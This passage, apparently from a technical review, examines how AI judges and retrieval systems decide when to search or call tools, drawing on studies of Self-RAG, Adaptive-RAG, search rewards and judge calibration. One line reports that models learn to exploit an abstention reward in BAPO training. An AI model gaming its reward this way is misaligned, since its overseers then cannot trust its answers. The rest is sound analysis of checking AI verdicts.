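A reflection token reproduces an annotator's view of whether a passage would help, rather than estimating the model's own chance of error. GPT-4 labelled instructions without seeing whether Llama 2 could answer them, so the label did not depend on whether the model would have been right. One of the solved examples is a question about the capital of France, labelled "yes" because documents could still help even though the fact is widely known. Another is a question about the area of a circle with a radius of 4, labelled "no" because a document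 containing that exact answer is unlikely to exist. A model trained on such labels can request a search for a fact it would have stated correctly, and not request one for a calculation it is about to get wrong.

The threshold does not change this. At a ratio of 0.5, the model is unsure which label the annotator would have chosen, but it may still be certain of the answer.

In the migration example, this difference could lead the token to better choices than the uncertainty rule. Suppose a developer trained a judge with labels of this kind, but covering database queries as well as web searches. Claim A, that the agent copied all 4,812 rows, is precise and can be checked against a record, so an annotator would probably label it "yes". The judge would then count the rows, even though it put the chance of an error at only 2%, and find that twenty-two are missing. Claim C, that the new layout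 is easier to maintain, is an opinion. GPT-4's second prompt gives subjective sentences as an example of those that need no retrieval, so the label would probably be "no", despite the judge's 50% doubt. The uncertainty rule with a 20% threshold made the wrong choice on both claims, skipping A and selecting C.

These results depend on the wording of the annotator's instructions. With the original question about web documents, claim A might be labelled "no", since no web page lists the company's row count. Claim C might be labelled "yes", because in one of the solved examples a search for health tips is approved on the ground that online sources might list some. Articles about good database design are just as easy to find, but they would not settle whether this layout is easier to maintain. The label therefore reflects checkability only as far as the annotator can guess what a search would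 return. It does not reflect stakes at all, since the creation date in claim B is as factual as the row count. An operator can lower δ for a whole task, but the same δ then applies to a one-dollar error and a five-thousand-dollar error in the same report.

*Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how well several triggers tracked what a model knows. Half of its 8,000 test cases call for a search because the model lacks the answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Self-RAG decided correctly on 56.0% of cases with the 7-billion-parameter model and 52.5% with the larger one. It did better, at 72.8% and 64.9%, on a separate test of whether an instruction needs factual knowledge at all, which is much closer to what GPT-4 was labelling. The comparison with the other methods is imperfect because Self-RAG started from a different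 version of Llama 2.

FLARE uses a computed score, searching when a drafted word has a low probability. It did no better, scoring 53.6% and 54.6% on the model's own knowledge. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration in chat models and small models.

### Separate questions for separate reasons to search

Cheng and colleagues' own method, Unified Active Retrieval, divides the decision into four yes-or-no questions and asks them in a fixed order:

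1. Does the user want a search? If so, search.
2. Does the request need factual knowledge? If not, answer without searching.
3. Does the answer change over time? If so, search.
4. Does the model already know the answer? Search only if it does not.

For each question, a small classifier reads the hidden state at the last word of the user's request. The language model stays unchanged and reads the request only once, so this adds negligible computation.

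Only the labels for the fourth question come from the model's own mistakes. Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model to each question in a trivia set and marked a trivia question as known only if all ten answers were correct. For the second question, they used GPT-4's labels in the Self-RAG data to find examples of requests that need no facts. For the third, they contrasted a set of questions about changing facts with ordinary trivia.

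Tested one at a time, the classifiers for the first three questions were right on 98.3%, 99.7% and 99.4% of cases. The classifier for the model's own knowledge reached only 72.6%, and training the whole 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier raised this only to 75.7%. Differences in style between the source datasets may partly explain the near-perfect scores. Even so, recognising a question's type looks far easier than predicting whether the model will get it wrong.

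Across six question sets, the smaller model averaged 43.1% accuracy without searching, 49.2% when it always searched and 50.5% with Unified Active Retrieval. The advantage was clearest on WebQuestions, where always searching lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.0%, while Unified Active Retrieval's classifiers searched for a quarter of the questions and reached 60.5%. The classifiers did worse on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, where they missed about a fifth of the searches and scored 59.7%, against 65.4% for always searching.

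An AI judge could keep the order of the questions even if it replaced the classifiers. The model's self-knowledge counts only for stable facts, and the current state of a company's database is not a stable fact. Under a rule to always check statements about the state of a system, the judge would count the rows for claim A however confident it was. None of the four questions covers whether a search could find the answer, and stakes affect the decision only if the user asks for a search because the matter is important.

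### Labels from what worked

In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to predict, from the question alone, which of three strategies to use: answering from memory, searching once, or searching repeatedly while reasoning. To get training labels, they ran all three strategies on 400 questions from each of six datasets and labelled each question with the simplest strategy that answered it correctly. If all three failed, they labelled the question "one search" if its dataset was designed around a single document, and "repeated search" if its dataset combined several documents.

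These labels partly reflect checkability, because they depend on whether the model failed and whether a search corrected the failure. The fallback rule removes that link for the hardest questions. No strategy answered them, which suggests that the available search could not settle them, yet their label always calls for a search. When Jeong and colleagues left out these fallback labels, which are based on the source set, the classifier's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.3%, but the system's answers got worse. They suggest this happened because the classifier had seen no examples of questions that every strategy got wrong.

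The classifier erred towards searching. It recognised only 31% of the questions that the model could answer from memory, sending 47% to a single search and 22% to repeated searches. Answering from memory took 0.35 seconds, while repeated searching took 27 seconds. On average across the six sets, FLAN-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 46.9 with the classifier and 48.9 when it always searched repeatedly, but it needed fewer than half as many steps with the classifier. With perfect labels, the model would have reached 56.3 in even fewer steps.

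Preferring the simplest successful strategy is a crude way to penalize searches. Every wrong answer counts the same, regardless of the stakes.

### Rewards for searching

Reinforcement learning does not need the separate label. The model tries a question many times, sometimes searching and sometimes not, and training makes the attempts that earned higher rewards more likely.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to search by giving it a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The prompt lets the model search any number of times if it judges that it lacks some knowledge. The model writes its reasoning and any search queries, a program inserts the results, and the loop continues until the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions. On seven question sets, the average relative improvement over standard ways of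 combining a model with a search engine was 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter one. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also trains a model to search by rewarding outcomes, in two stages and without worked examples.

Because the reward depends on the model's own answers, it can reflect the model's own errors, unlike GPT-4's labels. Searching increases the expected reward only if it makes a correct answer more likely, so the reward also reflects whether a search can help check the claim, although a model can still misjudge when a tool will help. But Search-R1 does not penalize a pointless search unless it leads the model to a wrong answer or uses up its search limit.

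Several later reward functions penalize searching. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes one called IKEA, in which the reward for a correct answer shrinks with each search. A wrong answer gets zero reward if the model did not search and a separately set amount if it did, so a developer can treat a wrong answer from memory differently from one given after an attempt to look it up.

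*SAAS* (2026) varies the penalty for searching by question. If the model can answer without searching, each search reduces the reward by an amount α. If it needs to search, only searches beyond a minimum number are penalized, and if the need is unclear, none are. With α = 0.1, a correct answer after two searches earns a reward of 0.8 on a question that needed none and 0.9 on a question that needed one. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so a model cannot gain by giving a quick wrong one.

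*LexiHorizon* (2026) instead gives a bonus for each tool call, up to 30. It was designed for keyword searches, where a model may have to try many phrasings before it finds the right document. The bonus is multiplied by the reward for accuracy, so a wrong answer earns no bonus. *BAPO* (2026) adds a reward for answering "I don't know" when every sampled attempt at a question has failed. It turns that reward off at some stages of training because models can learn to exploit it.

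All of these rewards require questions with known answers. To train a judge on claims like A, someone would first have to count the rows in many databases, and claims like C have no agreed answer to reward. The rewards also weight every question equally, though a developer could multiply them by how serious an error would be.

### A judge that learns to call tools

Most of these methods train a model to answer questions. Liu and Hua (2026), in *Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker*, trained a model to judge, although it judges the relevance of a web page to a search query. The model can answer "yes" or "no" immediately or call a web search tool first. Its score s is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

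In one example, the query is whether Venus is hotter than Mercury because it is closer to the Sun. The page gives the planets' order from the Sun and describes the atmosphere of Venus, but gives no temperatures. The model searched, found averages of 464°C for Venus and 167°C for Mercury, and judged the page relevant because it corrects the false premise that Venus is closer to the Sun.

After a first stage of training on pages already marked as relevant or irrelevant, Liu and Hua used reinforcement learning on 10,000 query–page pairs. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward works as follows:

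- If s is within 0.2 of the correct label (1 for relevant, 0 for irrelevant), the model earns 1 minus the difference.
- If s is further off and the model used no tool, it loses 1.
- If s is further off but the model used a tool, it earns 0.
- Each tool call costs 0.02.

Let p be the chance that the model is right without a tool and q the chance that it is right after one search, and suppose a right score earns a reward of exactly 1. Without a search, the expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With one search, the expected reward is q − 0.02. Searching has the higher expected reward when q − 0.02 > 2p − 1.

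If the search is useless, q equals p, and the condition becomes p < 0.98. The reward therefore favours even a useless search whenever the model has more than a 2% chance of being wrong, because searching cancels the penalty for a wrong answer. Checkability still affects the condition through q, but a low q does not stop the model from searching.

The table shows what this reward would favour for the four migration claims if a judge trained on it had the probabilities given earlier. It assumes that a check settles A, B and D, and that a web search leaves C as uncertain as before.

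| Claim | p | q | Reward without a check | Reward with a check | Gain | Cost if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Row count | 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 | $500 |
| B. Creation date | 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.78 | $1 |
| C. Easier to maintain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | $3 |
| D. Backup | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | $5,000 |

The judge earns the most reward by checking all four claims, including C, which no tool can settle. Checking adds the most reward on the two claims with the least at stake. If the judge could make only two checks, it would choose B and C, the same pair as under the uncertainty rule.

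The trained models hardly ever searched. The 4-billion-parameter version called the search tool for between 0% and 1.25% of pairs, depending on the test set, and the 8-billion version for at most 0.28%. The smallest version attempted a call every time, but its calls were badly formatted and failed. Liu and Hua take the low rates as evidence that the larger models search only when they need to. Under the reward, that would require the models to be right without a tool at least 98% of the time on nearly every pair, which is possible if most candidate pages are obviously irrelevant. But on BRIGHT, a set of difficult queries that require reasoning, the two larger models scored only 28.2 and 29.7 out of 100 on NDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten results are ordered, so they were evidently often wrong about the pages that mattered. The prompt may also have discouraged searching, since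 it asks the model to use tools as little as possible.

Liu and Hua also report that allowing tools raised the 8-billion-parameter model's BRIGHT score from 26.8 to 29.7, although the model searched for only about 0.05% of pairs, averaged over the twelve subsets. If each query had 100 candidate pages, those searches could have affected at most about one query in twenty, and the affected queries would have had to gain more than 50 points on average to produce this increase. Some other difference between the two runs probably contributed.

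When the penalty per tool call was raised to 0.1 or more, tool use fell and the rankings got slightly worse. The paper calls its reward asymmetric because the penalty for a wrong score is larger when the model has not searched. The reward penalizes accepting an irrelevant page and rejecting a relevant one equally. A judge of agents' reports would need a different reward, because accepting a false claim that a backup works can do far more harm than rejecting a true one.

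## Whether low confidence finds the errors

An uncertainty score can direct a judge's checks only if wrong verdicts tend to get higher scores than right ones. Most of the evidence for this comes from question answering, where researchers usually test a trigger by the accuracy of the final answers. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) also tested how well the scores themselves identify the questions a model gets wrong.

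### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

The study compared eight published retrieval systems, including versions of FLARE, DRAGIN, Rowen, SeaKR and Adaptive-RAG, with 27 general uncertainty scores, such as the average entropy of an answer's tokens. Every method used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the same search engine over Wikipedia. The test had 500 questions from each of six datasets. Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA mostly ask for one fact, while 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue require the model to combine several.

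Ten metrics covered the quality of the answers, the cost, and *self-knowledge*, meaning how well a method separates the questions a model can answer from memory from those it cannot. The model first answered every question without searching, and a question counted as known if the answer contained the reference answer. Five of the metrics compare a method's score with these labels:

- **AUROC** here measures how well the scores rank unknown questions above known ones, with 0.5 for guessing.
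- **Correlation** measures how closely the order of the scores follows the labels. Zero means no relation.
- **Accuracy** is the share of questions that the method classifies correctly as known or unknown.
- **Overconfidence** counts questions that the method treats as known although the model gets them wrong. For a judge, these would be missed errors.
- **Underconfidence** counts questions that the method treats as unknown although the model gets them right. For a judge, these would be unnecessary checks.

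The table gives the AUROC of seven methods.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Similarity of repeated answers | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
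| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Rowen, languages and models | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Mean entropy, one of the simplest scores, beat chance on every set. DRAGIN also relies on entropy, but its average was close to chance, and its correlation with the labels stayed between −0.07 and 0.12. Mean entropy needed about two model calls per question, SeaKR between 10 and 15, and the combined version of Rowen more than 50.

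SeaKR ranked the TriviaQA questions better than any other method in the table, but it classified every question as unknown and searched every time. Its underconfidence was therefore 64%, the share of questions the model could answer from memory. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had kept the threshold from the original SeaKR work, which used an older model. On 2WikiMultihopQA, SeaKR's ranking was worse than guessing, and they suggest that hidden states carry less information about whether a model can answer a complex question.

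Rowen had the opposite problem. It appeared to classify nearly every question as known, yet it searched about seven or more times per question. These results are hard to reconcile, so Rowen's low figures may be due to how the comparison converted its behaviour into a score for each question.

The comparison also favours the simple scores in one respect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted five kinds of classifier to each simple score and reported the one that gave the best answers, but left the published systems at their original settings. This could affect answer accuracy, overconfidence and underconfidence, but not AUROC, which is calculated without a classifier.

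Even the better scores are far from an ideal trigger, which would search exactly when the model was going to be wrong. Moskvoretskii and colleagues simulated one and found that the real methods did worse than it on both accuracy and the number of searches. Mean entropy has an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA, which means that in 28% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it ranks the wrong answer as the safer one.

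### Better answers from a trigger close to random

DRAGIN gave the most accurate answers of any method on 2WikiMultihopQA, although its trigger did slightly worse than guessing there. It answered 45.6% of questions correctly, compared with 31.8% for the model without search and 37.4% with one search per question. IRCoT, which has no uncertainty trigger and searches again after each sentence of reasoning, reached 45.4%. DRAGIN searched 2.9 times per question on average, so most of its advantage probably came from searching repeatedly rather than from when it searched.

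The arithmetic of a random trigger shows why. If a program searches on a randomly chosen share r of the questions, its expected accuracy is

accuracy without search + r × (accuracy with search − accuracy without search)

Suppose a program ran IRCoT on a random 90% of these questions and let the model answer the rest from memory. Its expected accuracy would be 31.8 + 0.9 × 13.6 = 44.0%, more than 12 points above the model alone, even though its choice of when to run IRCoT used no information about the questions.

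Across all the methods, the correlation between answer accuracy and AUROC was −0.02. Among the 27 simple scores, which all used the same search procedure, the correlation between the rankings on these two measures was 0.65. These results are consistent with most of the differences in accuracy coming from how the systems search rather than when they search.

The five simple uncertainty scores that Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined most closely triggered a search on at least 90% of questions in the datasets that require combining several facts, because the model could answer few of them from memory. Choosing when to search mattered on TriviaQA, where searching every time lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%. Using mean entropy to decide led to searches on 30% of those questions and an accuracy of 65.0%.

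A judge that checks claims could improve because it makes many checks, as DRAGIN did. To find out whether its trigger works, a developer would have to measure how often its unchecked verdicts were wrong.

The trigger may also work less well on material it was not tuned for. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted a classifier on one question set and tested it on another, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4% and sometimes rose. The classifiers' ability to tell which questions the model could answer from its own knowledge fell further in some cases and never improved. The classifiers also tended to search more often on the unfamiliar set, which probably protected the answers, but a judge with a fixed budget could not search more to compensate.

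### Errors made with confidence

AUROC averages over all errors, but for a judge it matters which errors get low scores. Suppose a report contains false statements and the judge accepts them. There are three cases to separate:

- **The judge does not know and is unsure.** It has never come across the fact, and its probabilities are spread over several answers. The score is high, and the rule sends the claim for a check.
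- **The judge does not know and is sure.** It lacks the fact, but the statement looks like many true ones. The score is low, and the rule accepts the claim.
- **The judge knows but errs while sure.** It would give the right answer if asked directly, but in this context it gives a wrong one with high probability. The rule accepts this claim too.

A judge can also know a fact but answer wrongly with low confidence. The high uncertainty score then triggers a check, as it does when the judge doesn't know the fact and is unsure.

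Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, set out to show that models sometimes err with confidence on facts they know. Their test has three steps:

1. **Knowledge.** The model answers a trivia question six times, once by taking the likeliest token at every step and five times with some randomness. The question counts as known only if all six answers match the reference answer.
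2. **Error.** The model gets the same question after an unrelated introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, or a story about two students that contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers keep the questions that it now answers wrongly.
3. **Certainty.** They measure the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two likeliest tokens, and *semantic entropy*, which groups repeated answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are.

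They set the boundary between certain and uncertain at the value that best separated wrong answers from right ones. They fitted it on equal numbers of each, which made it stricter than the natural mix would have. Even so, 10% to 40% of the errors were classed as certain. They had also discarded 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, to avoid marking correct answers wrong because they were worded differently.

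The problem was worse in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its errors. Its instruction-tuned version assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to about a fifth of its errors. Developers normally use instruction-tuned models as judges.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with more natural prompts, also tested whether models have stored the answers to questions labeled "known". It used *steering*, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states as it writes. The vector is the average hidden state for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. Steering gives the model no new facts, so it should correct an error mainly where the model has already stored the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions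 and 5% to 7% on unknown questions. This supports the distinction, although steering left most errors of both kinds in place.

Across four styles of prompt, some of which explicitly asked for accuracy, three models got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions wrong. Llama 3.1 named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but named the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

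Simhi and colleagues used natural-sounding prompts to elicit errors, and models made 9% to 43% of those errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the certainty measure. The prompts caused errors on 3.7% to 10.6% of the questions whose answers a model knew, so confident errors affected roughly 0.3% to 5% of those questions. This share is small, but a rule that checks only uncertain claims would miss nearly all of these errors.

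*HACK* then compared ways to catch errors, counting separately how many confident errors each method caught. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its answer did worst. Methods that withheld an answer when certainty was low did well on errors overall but much worse on confident errors, partly because similar measures had been used to select those errors for high certainty. Small classifiers that read the model's hidden states did best, especially when their training data included extra confident errors. Researchers have trained similar classifiers to estimate whether a model needs to call a tool.

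Asking the same model again does not reliably catch its confident errors. On Natural Questions, the confident errors a model made under two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for errors drawn at random, so some questions repeatedly drew confident wrong answers. When two different models both knew the answers, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%, which suggests that a second model would catch more errors than a second attempt by the same model.

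Neither study counts the errors a model makes when it doesn't know the answer but is sure of it. These may be the most common confident errors for a judge, and accepting a false row count in the migration example would be one. Trivia questions can't show how often a judge makes them, because they test a model's own answers, not its judgment of someone else's.

### How confident judges are when they are wrong

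Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Each pair has one correct answer and one subtly wrong one, and the judge has to pick the better one. They tested 14 models and measured confidence in up to three ways: a number from 0 to 100 stated by the judge, the share of ten repeated verdicts that matched the most common one, and the probability of the token naming the judge's choice.

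The paper's main measure, *expected calibration error*, groups verdicts by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A judge that was always 90% confident and right 60% of the time would have an error of 30 points.

GPT-4.1, a leading commercial model when it came out in 2025, picked the better answer in 63% of pairs. Its calibration error was 26 points for stated confidence, 35 for repeated verdicts and 34 for token probabilities. If the token-probability error was all overconfidence, the judge gave its chosen answers an average probability of about 98%. Repeating the verdict ten times did not help, since the ten verdicts must have nearly always agreed, even on most of the pairs it got wrong. The triggers computed from probabilities and repeated answers depend on these confidence estimates. The two most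 accurate judges in the stated-confidence test, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were right on about 77% of pairs, with a calibration error of about 12 points.

Calibration error alone does not show whether a judge is less confident when it is wrong. Tian and colleagues also report how accurate verdicts are when the stated confidence is within 10 points of either end of the scale. Most of these confidence scores are presumably near 100, since a judge seldom has almost no confidence in its own choice. The last column is calculated from their figures.

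| Judge | Verdicts that were wrong | Verdicts with extreme confidence | Wrong among these | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 38% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 43% | 46% | 34% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 80% | 89% | 80% | 90% |

GPT-4.1's stated confidence helped identify its errors. It was wrong on 17% of its most confident verdicts and 49% of the others. Checking all the others would include 83% of the errors but require checking 62% of the verdicts. Mistral-Nemo's confidence did not help, since 90% of its errors were among the verdicts it was most sure of. Its accuracy was also far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so either it systematically preferred the subtly wrong answer or the scoring required more than one correct choice per pair.

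JudgeBench is deliberately difficult, which may exaggerate the problem. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that models are most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. If judges behave the same way, a single threshold for all reports would lead to too many checks on easy claims and too few on hard ones, where most of the errors are likely to be.

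A judge's scores also change from one task to another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, gave 13 judges answers to eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, code and summaries, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. They measured the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Eight small judges averaged 0.41, four mid-sized ones 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.23, so only Claude did better than a constant 50%.

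The small judges gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one in 61% of pairs. This measures how well they told good answers from bad, not whether their doubtful verdicts were the wrong ones. When Afrin and Shihab moved a judge from one task to another, this figure changed by 12 points on average, up or down. Part of that change is noise, because each task had only 40 answers.

They also tried to repair the probabilities with *temperature scaling*, a formula with one adjustable number that makes every probability more or less extreme. Fitting it on 16 labelled answers from the new task improved the Brier score by 0.17 on average, but made it worse in 9% of cases. *Platt scaling*, a formula with two adjustable numbers, made the score worse in 34% of cases when they fitted it on a different task. Neither formula changes the order of the cases as long as it keeps higher probabilities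 higher. Recalibration can therefore help a judge that checks every case below a fixed confidence threshold, but not one that checks a fixed number of its least confident cases. Other methods can also set the threshold with guarantees.

Developers rarely look for these problems. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that work with AI judges assumes that the judges' confidence is calibrated without checking, although the standard measures of calibration need only a confidence score and a correctness label for each example. A judge's confidence can also depend on features of the text unrelated to whether it is true.

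### A thousand verdicts

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong, and its operator can run only 300 checks. The judge checks its 300 least confident verdicts, which include 70 of the errors. If a check corrects 80% of the errors it examines and never changes a correct verdict, the judge corrects 56 errors. Of the 44 that remain, 14 were checked but not corrected, and 30 were never checked.

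The table compares this with other ways of choosing what to check. The row for mean entropy is based on its average AUROC of 0.68 from the question-answering comparison and on the assumption that the scores of right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width.

| How the judge chooses | Checks | Errors examined | Errors corrected | Errors left | Never looked at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
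| No checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| At random | 300 | 30 | 24 | 76 | 70 |
| Ranking as good as mean entropy | 300 | 53 | 42 | 58 | 47 |
| The example | 300 | 70 | 56 | 44 | 30 |
| Perfect ranking | 300 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

In this example, the uncertainty rule is clearly worth using because it corrects more than twice as many errors as the same number of random checks. But the example favors the rule, because finding 70 of the errors requires an AUROC of about 0.8 under the same assumption, which is higher than any figure in the comparison of retrieval triggers above.

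Even if better tools corrected every error the judge checked, 30 of the 44 remaining errors would be left, because the judge never checked them. To catch those, the judge would need more checks, a score that ranks errors better, or a reason other than doubt to check a claim.

The operator would also have trouble noticing them. Of the 300 checked verdicts, 23% were wrong, compared with 4.3% of the 700 unchecked ones. The checks directly measure only the first rate. To estimate the second, the operator would have to check a random sample of the confident verdicts, which the uncertainty rule never selects.

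## Whether a check could settle the claim

The example of a thousand verdicts assumed that a check corrects 80% of the errors it examines and never makes a correct verdict wrong. Premise 2 of the argument for the uncertainty rule similarly assumes that some tool call will settle the claims a judge doubts most. But a judge may be unsure because it lacks a fact it could look up in a database, or because the claim has no definite answer, and its uncertainty score can be the same in both cases.

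### Four conditions

A claim is checkable if four conditions hold:

1. **A tool exists.** The judge can run some search, calculation, program or query that bears on the claim.
2. **The tool reaches the relevant evidence.** The call examines the thing the claim is about.
3. **The result is reliable.** The tool returns the true state of affairs, and not an outdated record or an error.
4. **The judge reads the result correctly.** The verdict changes if the result contradicts it, and otherwise stays.

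In the migration example, claim C, that the new layout is easier to maintain, fails the first condition. Tools can check the other claims, but a careless check can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the agent copied 22 customers twice and left out 22 others. Both tables then have 4,812 rows, so the counts match although claim A is false. Comparing individual customer numbers in the two tables would reveal the error with about the same effort. For claim D, the judge could easily confirm that a backup file exists, but would have to restore it to show that the company can. For claim B, if an administrator rebuilt the old table in 2021, the database's records may give that year as the creation date, even though the company has used the table since 2019.

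The probabilities of success at each stage multiply. If a tool exists and each of the other three conditions holds 90% of the time, given the ones before it, the check settles the claim about 73% of the time (0.9³). The search rule in *Decide Then Retrieve* similarly multiplies the probability of finding the right passages by the probability of using them. An uncertainty score computed before the check does not directly measure any of these probabilities.

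### Doubt that no search removes

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how uncertainty scores respond to three sources of doubt: missing knowledge, questions with several right answers, and ambiguous questions. They built 539 sets of three related questions by having GPT-5 rewrite existing questions and people correct the results. One original question asked for the two main factions in the English Civil War. The version with several right answers is "Name one of the two main factions". A version with a single answer might ask which faction fought for the king, and an ambiguous version might ask which side won, without naming the war.

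They then computed 16 uncertainty scores for five models. To compare the scores, they discarded the most uncertain answers first and measured how quickly the quality of the remaining answers improved. A result of 1 means the score is as good as a perfect ranking, and 0 means it is no better than discarding answers at random. The table gives averages over the five models for three of the scores.

| Uncertainty score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three kinds mixed |
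|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores did best when missing knowledge was the only source of doubt. A model looks less certain than it is when a question has several right answers. If it knows four equally good answers, it may give each a probability of 25%. The uncertainty of its answer is then ln 4, or about 1.39, the same as if it were guessing among four answers it knew nothing about.

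Ambiguity has the opposite effect. The models almost never asked what an ambiguous question meant. They picked one interpretation and answered it, with less uncertainty than on questions they got wrong. Like Lin and colleagues, Goloburda and colleagues argue that a model should respond to ambiguity by asking the user a question rather than searching. When a question has several correct answers, any of them is acceptable.

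These experiments covered question answering and left out models that reason at length before answering. A judge that writes only "true" or "false" cannot spread its probability over four good answers, so the effect on judges may be smaller. Claims B and C still have different sources of doubt. For B, the judge lacks a fact that one query can supply. The doubt about C comes partly from the vague word "easier" and partly from taste, since one engineer might prefer many small tables to a few large ones.

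A definition would help more than a search, because Claim C can't be checked until someone says what "easier to maintain" means. If the company decides it means fewer edits to change a customer's address, the judge can count the edits in both layouts.

Ambiguity can also keep the uncertainty rule from flagging a claim. Suppose the report adds that the agent moved all active customers. "Active" could mean customers with an open account or customers who ordered something in the past year. A judge that assumes the first meaning might put the chance of error at 3% and skip the check. If it did check, it would count the open accounts and confirm the claim, even if the agent had failed to move customers who ordered last month and then closed their accounts.

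### What a tool call changes

Wu and colleagues separated need from utility by running seven models on six tasks, once without a tool and once with a required tool call. Utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it, so a model that scores 0.85 alone can gain at most 0.15. In a third run, the models decided for themselves whether to call the tool.

Three tasks used web search: describing 500 entities from real chat logs, answering 500 questions from real users, and answering 314 short factual questions. The other three used a calculator for word problems with large numbers, chains of multiplications, and squares of numbers with up to 40 digits. The score on the entity task was the share of statements in a description that another model with web access judged correct.

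The table shows how compulsory search affected the 500 entity descriptions by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The study sorted the scores into three bands (up to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.9, and above 0.9) and counted any score of 0.9 or below as a case that needed the tool.

| Score without search | Cases | Moved up a band | Stayed in the same band | Moved down a band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or middle (need) | 350 | 154 (44%) | 188 (54%) | 8 (2%) |
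| High (no need) | 150 | not possible | 102 (68%) | 48 (32%) |

Most of the cases that needed a search did not improve, and nearly a third of those that didn't need one got worse. For the entity "Sky Blue", the model without search described the colour, and every statement in its answer was correct. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and an American women's team called Sky Blue FC. The model wrote about the two clubs instead, and its score fell from 1 to 0.58. The search tool worked, but the second condition failed because the evidence was about something else.

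Stronger models have the same problem. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself when to search on the entity task, it searched for 32% of the entities and scored 0.85, no better than without search. In hindsight, it could have scored 0.94 by searching for the right 39%. It searched about as often as it should have, but often for the wrong entities. On the short factual questions, requiring it to search lowered its score from 0.65 to 0.57.

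The 0.94 figure probably overstates what a better rule could achieve. GPT-5.5 ran with some randomness, so its two answers to the same question could differ even if the search had no effect. Always taking the better of two such answers raises the average through luck alone.

The calculator is free and exact, which removes most doubts about the tool. On squares of large numbers, GPT-OSS-120B went from 11% correct to 100%. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 got none right with or without the calculator. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model reached 66% on the same task, but requiring it to use the calculator cut its accuracy on word problems from 52% to 28%. Even with a perfect tool, a model has to enter the right expression and use the result properly. The two smaller models badly needed help and had a reliable tool but often failed, so a judge of similar ability might count the rows correctly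 and still give the wrong verdict.

### Why need is easier to predict

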